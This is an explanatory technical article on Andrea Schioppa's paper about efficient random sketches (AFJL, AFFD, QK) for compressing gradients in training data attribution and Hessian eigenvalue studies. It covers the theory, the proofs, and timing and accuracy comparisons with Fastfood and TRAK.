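# Andrea Schioppa's "Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape"

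## Background: gradients, Hessians and the cost of storing them

*Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (2024) is a machine learning paper by Andrea Schioppa, a researcher at Google DeepMind in Amsterdam. Several ways of studying a neural network require storing thousands or millions of vectors, each as long as the network's full list of parameters. For a network of practical size, those vectors soon become too large for any ordinary memory or disk. Schioppa compresses each vector with a sketch, a random linear map that nearly preserves lengths. The paper gives three such maps that run well on GPUs and TPUs, the chips used to train networks, and applies them to pre-trained language models.

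Schioppa first posted the paper in February 2024 under a title beginning "Gradient Sketches", then revised and renamed it in October. It appeared that year in the main track of NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference.

### Gradients and attribution

A network has $N$ parameters, collected in a vector $\theta$. The loss $L(\theta, x)$ measures how badly the network does on an example $x$. The loss gradient, $g_x = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x)$, is the vector of the loss's $N$ partial derivatives, one for each parameter. Gradient descent takes a small step against the gradient, from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_x$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

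Training data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. The natural standard is counterfactual. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), Koh and Liang ask how the model's predictions would change if a given point were missing from the training set. An exact answer for a training example $x$ and a test example $z$ requires training the network with and without $x$ and subtracting the two losses on $z$. Doing this for a million examples would take too much computation, so practical methods work from gradients at the network's existing parameters.

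The simplest of them comes from looking at a single training step. To first order, a step on $x$ changes the loss on $z$ as follows:

$$L(\theta - \eta g_x, z) \approx L(\theta, z) - \eta\, \langle g_x, g_z \rangle .$$

So the loss on $z$ falls in proportion to $\langle g_x, g_z \rangle$, the gradient dot product. The update on $x$ lowers the test loss when this value is positive and raises it when the value is negative (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) built the method TracIn on this expansion by adding up dot products over copies of the network saved during training. Schioppa's 2024 paper uses the plain dot product, at one set of parameters, as its attribution score.

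What the dot product leaves out is the rest of the training set. When one example goes missing and training runs to the end, the loss on all the other examples limits how far the parameters can drift, and it limits them more in some directions than in others. The Hessian $H$ records this. It is the $N \times N$ matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the rate at which the slope along parameter $i$ changes as parameter $j$ moves. Suppose training has reached a minimum, with $n$ examples in the set. Removing $x$ tilts the loss surface by $-g_x/n$, and the new minimum lies where the curvature cancels the tilt, at a displacement of $H^{-1} g_x / n$. The loss on $z$ then changes by about $\langle g_z, H^{-1} g_x \rangle / n$. Without the constant $1/n$, this is the influence function:

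$$\mathcal{I}(x, z) = \langle g_z, H^{-1} g_x \rangle .$$

If $H$ is the identity matrix, the score reduces to the gradient dot product. Otherwise the two can differ even in sign. For example, suppose a model has two parameters and its loss curves sharply in one and gently in the other, so that $H$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. If $g_x = (1, 1)$ and $g_z = (1, -0.5)$, the dot product is $+0.5$, but the influence function gives $0.01 - 0.5 = -0.49$, because the parameters move very little in the sharply curved direction, where the two gradients agree. For real networks, $H$ often has no usable inverse, so later work commonly replaces it with a related curvature matrix and adds a small multiple of the identity, as Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) do in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*.

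No one can write down $H$ itself for a large network. What software can compute is the Hessian-vector product, or HVP, which is $Hv$ for one chosen vector $v$. It is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along $v$:

$$Hv = \lim_{t \to 0} \frac{\nabla L(\theta + t v) - \nabla L(\theta)}{t} .$$

Automatic differentiation computes this limit exactly by differentiating the gradient computation once more in the direction $v$. The result is a vector of $N$ numbers. Time and memory grow in proportion to $N$, as they do for a gradient, and the computation never forms the matrix.

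*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2021; AAAI 2022) used repeated HVPs to find the few eigenvectors of $H$ with the largest eigenvalues, and inverted the matrix only within the space they span. This ran three to four orders of magnitude faster than the standard method and scaled to models of 300 million parameters. One test scored 100 million noisy German-English sentence pairs by each pair's influence on itself, then trained a translation model on the 10% with the lowest scores. That model reached 30.8 BLEU, a measure of translation quality, against 17.8 for a model trained on all the pairs. However, the search for eigenvectors used a lot of memory because it built up a basis of about 200 vectors, each as long as the full gradient. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) then found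 that influence scores predict the effect of only a limited number of fine-tuning steps. The 2024 sketching paper returns to the memory problem.

### What the vectors take up

Suppose a model has $N = 2^{27}$ parameters, or about 134 million. This is close to the size of RoBERTa and BART, two of the language models in Schioppa's experiments, but very small by 2026 standards. Suppose also that the training set has $2^{20}$ examples, or about a million, and that each number takes 4 bytes to store.

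| Object | Numbers to store | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient | $2^{27}$ | 512 MiB |
| Gradients of all $2^{20}$ examples | $2^{47}$ | 512 TiB |
| One sketch with $D = 2^{13}$ | $2^{13}$ | 32 KiB |
| Sketches of all $2^{20}$ examples | $2^{33}$ | 32 GiB |
| Dense $D \times N$ matrix for making the sketches | $2^{40}$ | 4 TiB |

Compressing the training set's gradients by a factor of 16,384 reduces them from a size that needs a data centre to one that fits on a laptop's disk. However, the obvious way to compress them is with a dense random projection matrix, which takes 128 times as much storage as all the compressed gradients together (last row).

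Recomputing the training gradients for every question about the model would avoid storing them, but it requires a pass over the whole training set each time. Heo and colleagues give this as the reason to compute the gradients once and keep them. Larger models also need more storage per gradient. Heo and colleagues put a single gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 GB, even at 2 bytes per number.

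Using HVPs to find the large eigenvalues of $H$ raises the same storage problem. The method starts from a random vector, applies $H$ repeatedly, and makes each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Without that correction, rounding errors ruin the result, so every earlier vector must be stored. At $N = 2^{27}$, storing 90 vectors, about the number in the earlier work that Schioppa builds on, takes 45 GiB, and storing a thousand takes 500 GiB. With sketches of length $2^{20}$, the thousand fit into about 4 GiB.

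### Why preserved lengths are enough

In slides for the conference, Schioppa describes a sketch as a linear projection to a lower-dimensional space that approximately preserves distances and inner products. The formal condition mentions only lengths. A random linear map $\Phi$ from $N$ to $D$ dimensions is a sketch if, for any fixed vector $x$,

$$P\big( (1-\varepsilon)\|x\| \le \|\Phi x\| \le (1+\varepsilon)\|x\| \big) \ge 1 - \delta .$$

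Here $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated distortion and $\delta$ is the probability of exceeding it. Only $\Phi$ is random, so the condition must hold for every input $x$. In practice, one draws $\Phi$ once and applies it to every vector. The textbook example is the dense projection, a full $D \times N$ matrix of independent random entries with variance $1/D$.

For a dense projection, $\delta$ shrinks exponentially as $\varepsilon^2 D$ grows, so a $D$ of order $\varepsilon^{-2} \log M$ is enough to preserve the lengths of all $M(M-1)/2$ pairwise differences between $M$ vectors with high probability. This is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which *GraSS* (2025), a later paper on compressing gradients, states in the same form. The required $D$ does not depend on the original dimension $N$, and for a fixed $\varepsilon$, a tenfold larger training set adds only a constant to it.

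Attribution needs dot products, though, and the condition is about lengths. The polarisation identity connects them:

$$\langle x, y \rangle = \tfrac{1}{4}\left( \|x+y\|^2 - \|x-y\|^2 \right) .$$

Since $\Phi$ is linear, $\Phi x + \Phi y$ is the sketch of $x + y$, and likewise for the difference. The identity therefore holds for the sketched vectors too, with $\Phi(x+y)$ and $\Phi(x-y)$ on the right. Take $x$ and $y$ of length 1 and suppose the map preserves the lengths of both $x+y$ and $x-y$, which fails with probability at most $2\delta$. Each squared length is then off by a factor of at most $2\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2$, and the squared lengths of $x+y$ and $x-y$ always add up to 4. Putting the original lengths back in gives

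$$\big| \langle \Phi x, \Phi y \rangle - \langle x, y \rangle \big| \le (2\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2)\, \|x\|\, \|y\| .$$

The right-hand side contains the product of the two lengths, not the dot product. This matters for attribution because the error can be large relative to a small score. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bound is about a tenth of $\|x\|\|y\|$. If the cosine of the angle between two gradients is 0.8, the sketched score is within 13% of the true one. If the cosine is 0.05, the sketched score could have the wrong sign.

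This is a worst case, but typical errors behave the same way. For a dense Gaussian projection with $D = 2^{13}$, the sketched dot product of two perpendicular unit vectors varies around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{D}$, or about 0.011. If we compare one test gradient with a million unrelated training gradients, the largest score will be near 0.05 by chance, ahead of an example whose true cosine is 0.03. A short sketch can therefore find strongly related examples but cannot rank the many weakly related ones. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.001 requires a $D$ of about $2^{20}$, which increases the storage for the sketches from 32 GiB to 4 TiB.

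### Layer selection and dense projection

Before Schioppa's paper, people who wanted gradient-based scores for large models mostly had two ways around the storage problem, and often combined them.

Layer selection keeps only the part of the gradient that belongs to one layer or a few. Garima and colleagues list "cherry-picking layers" among the things that make TracIn scale. The full dot product is a sum of one dot product per layer, and there is no guarantee that the terms kept will track the total. Advice on which layer to keep also conflicts. *Select or Project?* (Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) cites several papers that use the final layers and one that found these a poor choice for language models and recommended the word embeddings. In the 2021 paper by Schioppa and colleagues, the best average precision at finding deliberately scrambled translations fell from 54.4 with all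 layers to 28.5 with the last three decoder layers. The selected part of the gradient can also still be large. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model that Hinterleitner and colleagues study, one weight matrix of a feed-forward block has 16.8 million entries, so its gradient takes up 67 MB per example at 4 bytes per entry.

Dense projection keeps every layer and has the sketching guarantee, but it needs the $D \times N$ matrix. This is manageable when $D is very small. The 2021 paper used dense projections to as few as 10 dimensions as a baseline, and in the translation experiment they scored 28.6 BLEU, close to the more elaborate method's 30.8. When $D$ is in the thousands, the matrix no longer fits in memory. *TRAK* (2023), an attribution method built on random projection, therefore generates the matrix in chunks on the GPU and discards each chunk after use. This avoids storing the whole matrix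 but doesn't reduce the arithmetic. Each gradient still needs $N \times D$ multiplications, which is $2^{40}$ or about a trillion in the example above, and the time per gradient grows in proportion to $D$. The method also depends on hand-written code for NVIDIA's chips.

Schioppa's alternative is a family of structured maps that need memory proportional to $N$ and time proportional to $N \log N$, whatever the value of $D$. For $N = 2^{27}$, $N \log_2 N$ is under 4 billion. Schioppa uses these maps in three ways. In training data attribution, they make it possible to store one compressed gradient for each training example. In the study of the Hessian, they compress the vectors that the eigenvalue search has to keep, one for each step. The third use is measuring intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of random directions to which training can be restricted while still reaching a set share,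 usually 90%, of full performance. Here the map's transpose turns $D$ adjustable numbers into a change to all $N$ parameters, and gradient descent updates only those $D$ numbers. Earlier measurements of intrinsic dimension used a structured map called the Fastfood transform, whose shortcomings motivated Schioppa's designs.

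## How the three sketching algorithms work and what is proved about them

Schioppa's three sketching algorithms are AFJL, AFFD and QK. AFJL modifies the fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform, a 2006 sketch, and AFFD modifies Fastfood. QK came from an experiment with a component that AFJL and AFFD share.

### The fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform

A projection takes less computation when most of the matrix's entries are zero, but such a matrix distorts sparse vectors. For example, if $N = 2^{27}$, $D = 2^{13}$ and the matrix has 1.6 million non-zero entries in random places, at least 98% of its 134 million columns contain only zeros. The matrix would then almost always map a vector with a single non-zero coordinate to zero.

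Ailon and Chazelle (2006), in *Approximate Nearest Neighbors and the Fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform*, avoid this by spreading the vector out before projecting it:

$$\Phi(x) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\, G_s H_N B\, x .$$

The matrices act from right to left:

- $B$ is diagonal and flips the sign of each coordinate with probability one half.
- $H_N$ is the Walsh–Hadamard matrix. All its entries are $\pm 1/\sqrt{N}$, and it preserves lengths. It comes from a doubling rule that puts $H_n$, $H_n$, $H_n$ and $-H_n$ in the four quarters of $H_{2n}$ and divides by $\sqrt{2}$. The same rule gives a way to multiply by $H_N$ in about $N \log_2 N$ steps.
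- $G_s$ is a sparse $D \times N$ matrix of Gaussian numbers. For a set of $M$ vectors it has on the order of $D \log^2 M$ non-zero entries, which for a million vectors gives the 1.6 million above.

$H_N$ turns a vector with one non-zero coordinate into one with $N$ coordinates of equal size. Because $H_N$ is its own inverse, it also turns some spread-out vectors into vectors with one non-zero coordinate, but the random signs in $B$ make that very unlikely for any given input. If $x$ has length 1, the chance that some coordinate of $H_N B x$ exceeds $t/\sqrt{N}$ in absolute value is at most $2N e^{-t^2/2}$. At $N = 2^{27}$ and $t = 7$, this is below 1%. Schioppa calls the spreading step a pre-conditioner.

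### Fastfood and implicit sketching

Le, Sarlos and Smola (2014), in *Fastfood*, had a different purpose. They worked on kernel machines, a family of classifiers that turn each input into a longer vector of random features. Fastfood therefore goes up in dimension, from $D$ to $N$. It stacks $N/D$ blocks of the form

$$u \mapsto \sigma\, H_D\, G\, \Pi\, H_D\, B\, u ,$$

where $G$ is a diagonal matrix of independent standard Gaussians, $\Pi$ is a random permutation stored as a look-up table, and $\sigma$ is a normalising constant. Each block has its own $B$, $G$ and $\Pi$, so the whole map needs about $3N$ stored numbers. Le and colleagues proved that the features give unbiased, low-variance estimates of the Gaussian kernel, a standard measure of similarity. As *Recycling Randomness with Structure for Sublinear time Kernel Expansions* (2016) points out, their analysis is limited to that kernel.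 It does not establish that the map preserves lengths when someone uses it to compress.

Compressing a gradient requires the transpose, from $N$ down to $D$. Work on intrinsic dimension got it indirectly. Write $\Phi^\top$ for Fastfood and let $\omega$ be a vector of $D$ adjustable numbers. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\omega L(\theta_0 + \Phi^\top \omega)\big|_{\omega = 0} = \Phi\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta_0) .$$

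Differentiating the loss with respect to $\omega$ thus returns a compressed gradient without requiring code for $\Phi$. Schioppa calls this an implicit sketch. An explicit sketch computes the full gradient first and then applies $\Phi$ to it. Both give the same vector but use different amounts of computing resources.

### Why Fastfood is not a valid sketch

Cut the gradient $x$ into $N/D$ blocks $x_b$ of length $D$. The transposed map is

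$$\Phi(x) = \sigma \sum_b B_b\, H_D\, \Pi_b^\top\, G_b\, H_D\, x_b .$$

Transposing reverses the order of the matrices, so the random signs now come last and nothing randomises the input before the Hadamard matrix acts on it. Schioppa's proof exploits this. Let every block be zero except $x_1$, and choose $x_1$ so that $H_D x_1$ is the first coordinate vector, $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$. Such an $x_1$ is easy to write down: all its $D$ entries equal $1/\sqrt{D}$. The matrix $G_1$ multiplies the single remaining entry by one Gaussian number $g_1$, and the matrices after it preserve lengths. Hence

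$$\|\Phi(x)\| = \sigma\, |g_1| .$$

The true length is 1, so $\sigma$ must be 1 for the squared sketched length to be right on average. The sketched length is then the absolute value of one standard Gaussian, which falls between 0.9 and 1.1 with probability 0.097. Increasing $D$ does not change this probability, because the formula no longer depends on $D$. Fastfood is therefore not a valid sketch, since a valid sketch's failure probability can be made as small as one likes by choosing a large enough $D$.

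Fastfood still worked on real gradients in Schioppa's tests on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, where it was about as accurate as AFFD at the same $D$. He conjectures that a gradient has zero probability of being exactly one of the inputs on which Fastfood fails. That condition is slightly too weak, because inputs close to a bad one fail almost as badly. Gradients would also have to stay well away from such inputs, which is plausible when their mass is spread across many blocks and the sketched length averages over many Gaussians.

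### Replacing look-ups with small matrices

Speed is a separate problem, and it also affects the fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform. $G_s$ and $\Pi$ both make the chip read a very long vector in random order. GPUs and TPUs multiply dense matrices quickly but handle scattered reads poorly. *FlashSketch* (Dwaraknath, Kim and Pilanci, 2026) describes the same problem on GPUs, where arithmetic is fast compared with moving data, and random sparsity prevents a program from reliably reusing the chip's fast local memory. *GraSS* reports the problem for its own sparse projection, where parallel threads also compete to write to the same output entry.

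Schioppa's solution uses the fact that a large Hadamard matrix is a Kronecker product of smaller ones, $H_{AB} = H_A \otimes H_B$. To apply $H_A \otimes H_B$ to a vector of length $AB$, one writes the vector as an $A \times B$ table, then multiplies every column by $H_A$ and every row by $H_B$. Since $2^{27} = 512^3$, a gradient of that length can be arranged as a $512 \times 512 \times 512$ cube, and applying a $512 \times 512$ Hadamard matrix along each of the three axes gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by $H_N$.

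The program can then shuffle the rows or columns of each small matrix once, when it creates the matrix, and this shuffles the rows or columns of the full $H_N$. The three tables have 1,536 entries in total instead of 134 million. A shuffled $512 \times 512$ matrix is still an ordinary dense matrix, so sketching a gradient involves no look-ups.

Multiplying by three dense factors takes more arithmetic than the recursive method, with 1,536 multiplications per coordinate instead of 27 additions or subtractions. The total still grows as $N \log N$ for a fixed factor size, but the constant is about 57 times larger. The dense method is still faster on accelerators because they are much better at dense multiplication than at scattered reads. Schioppa recommends factors of up to about 1,024 columns.

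### AFFD and AFJL

AFFD applies the following map, in which $R_D$ keeps the first $D$ coordinates and drops the rest:

$$\Phi(x) = R_D\Big( \sqrt{\tfrac{N}{D}}\; H_N^{\pi_2}\, G_v\, H_N^{\pi_1}\, B\, x \Big) .$$

AFFD flips random signs, spreads the vector with a row-permuted Hadamard matrix, multiplies each coordinate by its own Gaussian number, mixes the coordinates again with a column-permuted Hadamard matrix, and truncates the result. Unlike transposed Fastfood, it works on the whole vector instead of separate blocks and flips signs before applying the first Hadamard matrix. The input on which transposed Fastfood fails therefore causes no problem for AFFD. AFFD stores $N$ signs and $N$ Gaussians. At $N = 2^{27}$, the Gaussians take up 512 MiB, as much as one gradient.

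AFJL leaves out the final mixing:

$$\Phi(x) = R_D\Big( \sqrt{\tfrac{N}{D}}\; G_v\, H_N^{\pi_1}\, B\, x \Big) .$$

AFJL amounts to the fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform with a diagonal Gaussian matrix in place of the sparse one. It needs about half the arithmetic of AFFD, but Schioppa proves nothing about it.

A simple example shows that AFJL needs the missing step to work on every input. The example has three factors of width 512, any $D$ up to $2^{18}$, and an input $x$ whose only non-zero entries are two equal values $2^{18}$ places apart. The sketch keeps the first $D$ coordinates, which all come from a single row of the first factor. The two entries share their position on the other two axes of the cube, so they either reinforce each other in all $D$ retained coordinates or cancel in all of them. The sketched length is therefore about 1.41 times the true length or exactly zero, each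 with probability one half. AFFD avoids this because its second Hadamard matrix mixes all $N$ coordinates before the truncation. In real gradients, which have mass on millions of coordinates, such cancellations tend to average out, and AFJL performs well on GPT-2.

All these maps are linear, which helps when a model's parameters are split across several chips. In Schioppa's code for that case, each chip sketches its own slice of the gradient with its own random numbers, and the chips then sum the resulting vectors of length $D$.

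### QK

Schioppa also tried replacing the Hadamard matrix with a random orthogonal matrix $Q$, built as a Kronecker product of small random rotations. Since $Q$ is already random, it makes the sign flips unnecessary. QK drops the Gaussians too and uses $Q$ alone:

$$\Phi(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{N}{D}}\; \big( Q^{(1)} \otimes Q^{(2)} \otimes \cdots \otimes Q^{(K)} \big)\, x .$$

Each factor $Q^{(i)}$ consists of the first $D_i$ rows of a random $B_i \times B_i$ rotation. The widths $B_i$ multiply to $N$ and the row counts $D_i$ multiply to $D$. Earlier work on generalisation bounds used two Gaussian factors without proving that the result was a sketch. QK allows more factors, which reduces storage.

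For $N = 2^{27}$, QK can use three factors of width 512 with 16, 16 and 32 rows. Then $D = 16 \times 16 \times 32 = 2^{13}$, and QK stores $512 \times (16 + 16 + 32) = 32{,}768$ numbers. These take 128 KiB, while the dense matrix would take 4 TiB. Applying QK shrinks the $512 \times 512 \times 512$ cube one axis at a time, first to $16 \times 512 \times 512$, then to $16 \times 16 \times 512$, and finally to $16 \times 16 \times 32$. This takes about 2.2 billion multiplications, roughly 500 times fewer than the dense projection.

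The tutorial code in the paper's appendix computes a different sketch. It applies three full $512 \times 512$ rotations and keeps the first $D$ numbers of the flattened result. When $D = 2^{13}$, these numbers use 1 row of the first factor, 16 of the second and all 512 of the third. This is formally still QK, with $D_1 = 1$, but if the gradient is non-zero only within one of the cube's 512 slices, the sketched length scales with the absolute value of a single, nearly Gaussian random number, as in Fastfood's failure. The code also stores 24 times as many numbers as the definition requires. Schioppa presents it as a tutorial, so the code behind his measurements may differ, but anyone reusing it should truncate each factor separately.

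### What the theorems guarantee

Schioppa proves the length condition for AFFD and QK only. For AFFD, and for any $\delta_1 > 0$, the probability of an error larger than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$\delta = \delta_1 + 2 \exp\!\left( - \frac{C \varepsilon^2 D}{4 \log^2 (2N/\delta_1)} \right),$$

where $C$ is a constant that the paper does not compute. The proof starts from the spread-out vector $u = H_N^{\pi_1} B x$, none of whose coordinates is large, except with probability $\delta_1$. The squared length of the sketch then splits into two parts:

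$$\|\Phi(x)\|^2 = \sum_j g_j^2 u_j^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} b_{jk}\, g_j g_k .$$

The first sum stays near 1 because it averages over many Gaussians and none dominates. The second should stay near zero, but the same Gaussians enter every output coordinate, so the independence argument of Ailon and Chazelle doesn't apply. Schioppa instead uses the Hanson–Wright inequality, which bounds how far a quadratic expression in independent random variables deviates from its mean. The bound depends on the size of the coefficients $b_{jk}$, and the structure of the Hadamard matrix makes most of them zero.

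The proof bounds the spectral norm of the coefficient matrix by its largest entry, which is not valid in general, but the largest row sum is a valid bound and leads to the same theorem. The argument also holds for every fixed choice of permutations, so shuffling only inside the factors does not weaken the theorem for AFFD.

For QK the bound is

$$\delta = 2 \sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp\!\Big( -4 C D_i \big( (1+\varepsilon)^{1/K} - 1 \big)^2 \Big) .$$

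The proof applies the factors one at a time. The length after each step is a smooth function of a large random rotation, and such a function is rarely far from its average.

A user cannot choose $D$ from either formula alone. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $N = 2^{27}$ and $\delta_1 = 0.01$, and assuming $C = 1$, the AFFD bound on the failure probability at $D = 2^{13}$ is about 1.9, and a bound above 1 gives no information. Lowering it to 0.02 requires a $D$ of about 1.2 million. For QK with 16, 16 and 32 rows, the bound is about 5.5, and lowering it to 0.02 would require about 1,370 rows per factor, but each factor has only 512. The true constants may be quite different, and the two theorems need not share one. The theorems do establish how the required $D$ grows. For AFFD, it grows as $\varepsilon^{-2}$ times a factor of order $\log^2 N$.

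For QK, the required $D$ grows much faster as the error $\varepsilon$ shrinks, for two reasons. Errors compound across factors, so a total error of 10% allows only about 3.2% for each of three factors, which is where the $K$-th root comes from. Each factor's accuracy also depends on its own row count, here 16 or 32, instead of on the product of all three, 8,192. Each $D_i$ has to grow as $\varepsilon^{-2}$, so $D$ grows as $\varepsilon^{-2K}$. Halving the error multiplies the required $D$ by 4 for AFFD and by 64 for QK with three factors.

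This is partly a weakness of QK itself, not just of the proof. If $x$ is a Kronecker product $a \otimes b \otimes c$, the sketched length is a product of three separate estimates made from 16, 16 and 32 numbers. The squared length of the sketch then has a standard deviation of about 57% of the true value, compared with 1.6% for a dense projection with the same $D$. QK does better on most vectors, which don't have this form, but it still needed a longer sketch than AFFD in Schioppa's GPT-2 tests.

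Other ways of using Kronecker structure have better guarantees. *Faster Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms via Kronecker Products* (Jin, Kolda and Ward, 2019) analyses a related map with $d$ factors and shows that a dimension of order $\varepsilon^{-2} \log^{2d-1}(p) \log N$ is enough for $p$ points. Adding factors therefore raises the power of $\log p$ but not the power of $1/\varepsilon$. *Johnson-Lindenstrauss Embeddings with Kronecker Structure* (2021) improves and generalises these results.

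None of these guarantees for gradient dot products automatically extends to influence functions. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) points out that the usual Johnson–Lindenstrauss argument does not cover the inverse curvature matrix.

### Measured costs

Schioppa timed all five methods on gradients of GPT-2, with $D$ between $2^{17}$ and $2^{22}$, on an NVIDIA V100 GPU and a TPUv2. The results for explicit sketching with the standard pre-conditioners are:

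| Method | GPU time | GPU peak memory | TPU time | TPU peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss | 123 ms | 6.9 GB | 8,997 ms | 3.0 GB |
| AFJL | 116 ms | 2.9 GB | 89 ms | 2.7 GB |
| Fastfood | 197 ms | 4.1 GB | 8,694 ms | 4.3 GB |
| AFFD | 205 ms | 3.2 GB | 134 ms | 2.8 GB |
| QK | 82 ms | 1.7 GB | 64 ms | 1.1 GB |

On the TPU, removing the look-ups makes AFJL about 100 times faster than the method it replaces, and AFFD about 65 times faster. On the GPU, removing them hardly changes the time and mostly saves memory. The fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform becomes slower and uses more memory as $D$ grows, because $G_s$ gains entries, and it ran out of GPU memory above $D = 2^{20}$. QK was the fastest method on both chips and needed the least memory.

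Implicit sketching was slower than explicit sketching in every case, even though the user never handles the full gradient. On the GPU, AFJL took 231 ms in implicit mode against 116 ms in explicit mode, and QK took 116 ms against 82 ms. Schioppa suspects extra memory traffic. A likely cause is that implicit mode runs the transform twice, once to compute $\theta_0 + \Phi^\top \omega$ and again, transposed, when differentiating.

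The choice of pre-conditioner matters only on the GPU. Replacing the Hadamard matrix with the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which spreads out sparse vectors equally well, cut AFFD's time from 205 to 104 ms and AFJL's from 116 to 71 ms, but raised peak memory by about 1 GB. Using the random rotation $Q$ instead cut the times to 142 and 81 ms with no extra memory. The AFFD theorem as stated does not cover the FFT version, because its proof relies on the Hadamard matrix's pattern of signs. The paper reports that explicit mode and the FFT reduce wall time by about 70% and 62%, but these figures are speed-up ratios minus one, and the times fell by about 40%.

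The comparison uses programs written in JAX, a general-purpose Python library without native support for sparse matrices. Code written for one type of chip can change the ranking. Dwaraknath and colleagues restrict a sparse matrix's non-zero entries to blocks that suit a GPU's memory and supply their own low-level code for it. On an RTX 4090, their method approximated tables of dot products about 16 times faster on average than a Hadamard-based sketch. The slowdown from look-ups on GPUs is therefore avoidable, but avoiding it took a matrix and a program designed together for NVIDIA hardware. Schioppa's maps need only standard matrix operations, and the same code runs on GPUs and TPUs.

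## Attribution accuracy, and what the sketches add to TRAK and LoGra

Schioppa judges a shortcut by how well its scores reproduce the dot products of full gradients. He computes both for $2^{12}$ pairs of examples and takes their Pearson correlation $r$. The models are GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103, and BART, fine-tuned on the question-answering dataset zsRE.

### One layer against the whole gradient

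Layer selection does badly on this test. With GPT-2, the gradient of the token embeddings gives a correlation of only 0.16. The six layers in Schioppa's table give 0.75, 0.89, 0.90, 0.89, 0.78 and 0.38, so the last layer, a common choice, is the worst of the six. With BART, the correlations run from 0.41 to 0.91, with 0.54 for the token embeddings and 0.70 for the last decoder layer. No obvious rule for choosing a layer works for both models.

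Schioppa also compared the ten largest eigenvalues of the full Hessian with the ten largest of the Hessian restricted to one layer. Because the two sets might differ only in scale, he allowed a linear rescaling before measuring the error. The mean relative error still ranged from 0.16 to 0.72. The paper's captions are slightly inaccurate, giving a minimum error of about 0.20 and a maximum correlation of about 0.90.

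These figures measure agreement with the full gradient, not how well attribution scores predict the results of retraining. *TRAK* tests those predictions with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). It draws 100 random halves of the training set and trains five models on each. For a given test example, it predicts the output of the models trained on each half by adding up the attribution scores of the training examples in that half. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the real outputs, averaged over test examples. On three classification tasks, replacing full gradients with last-layer features lowered TRAK's LDS from 0.516 to 0.198, from 0.413 to 0.120 and from 0.589 to 0.195. So Schioppa's warning against relying on one layer also holds under the LDS, a test he did not run, at least for the last layer.

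### How long the sketch has to be

The smallest $D$ that passes each level of correlation on the dot-product test is:

| Method | $r > 0.95$ | $r > 0.98$ | $r > 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFFD | $2^{10}$ | $2^{12}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| AFJL | $2^{12}$ | $2^{13}$ | $2^{15}$ |
| QK | $2^{14}$ | $2^{16}$ | $2^{17}$ |

AFFD exceeds 0.95 with 1,024 numbers. No single GPT-2 layer exceeds 0.90, even with its complete gradient, which has about 7 million entries.

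All three methods need a sketch eight times longer to raise $r$ from 0.95 to 0.99, which is about what random error would produce. If the sketched score is the true score plus noise with variance proportional to $1/D$, this increase requires 5.3 times less variance, and so a sketch 5.3 times longer. The table contains only powers of two, so this rounds up to 8.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much the true scores vary. At $D = 2^{10}$, a dense projection has noise of about 0.03 in the cosine between two gradients. If AFFD behaves similarly and the gradients have similar lengths, a correlation of 0.95 means the true cosines have a standard deviation of about 0.1. The strongly related pairs then account for much of the agreement, so the sketch may rank weakly related examples poorly even when the correlation over all pairs is high.

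### TRAK's projection

TRAK treats the trained network as a linear model whose inputs are gradients of the network's output. It projects the gradient of each training example $i$ to a vector $\phi_i$ of length $D$ and stacks these vectors as the rows of a matrix $\Phi$. For one model, the score of example $i$ for a test example $z$ is

$$\tau_i(z) = \phi(z)^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi_i \,(1 - p_i),$$

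where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of example $i$. This is an influence function with $\Phi^\top\Phi$ as the curvature matrix. TRAK then averages over several separately trained models.

Sources disagree about how TRAK computes the projection. *GraSS* describes it as a fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform. The appendix to *TRAK* describes a dense matrix of Gaussian or $\pm 1$ entries, and Schioppa also calls the projection dense. The timings in *GraSS* look like those of a dense matrix. On a model that generates music, the method labelled as a fast transform took 101, 156 and 270 seconds at $D$ of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192. The time grew roughly linearly with $D$, whereas a real fast transform would have taken about the same time at all three values.

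Schioppa timed TRAK's program against his own methods on a V100 GPU:

| $D$ | TRAK | AFFD | QK |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{12}$ | 359 ms | 213 ms | 84 ms |
| $2^{13}$ | 594 ms | 207 ms | 87 ms |
| $2^{14}$ | 1,078 ms | 207 ms | 91 ms |
| $2^{16}$ | 3,969 ms | 219 ms | 82 ms |
| $2^{18}$ | 15,500 ms | 209 ms | 90 ms |

At $2^{18}$ dimensions, TRAK's dense projection takes 74 times as long as AFFD. But AFFD needs only $2^{13}$ dimensions to reach a correlation of 0.99 on dot products, and there TRAK takes 2.9 times as long. If the trend holds down to $2^{10}$, where AFFD's correlation is still above 0.95, TRAK would take about 180 ms, slightly less than AFFD. TRAK's projection is therefore quite usable for plain dot products on an NVIDIA GPU, though it is slower than AFFD at the larger dimensions.

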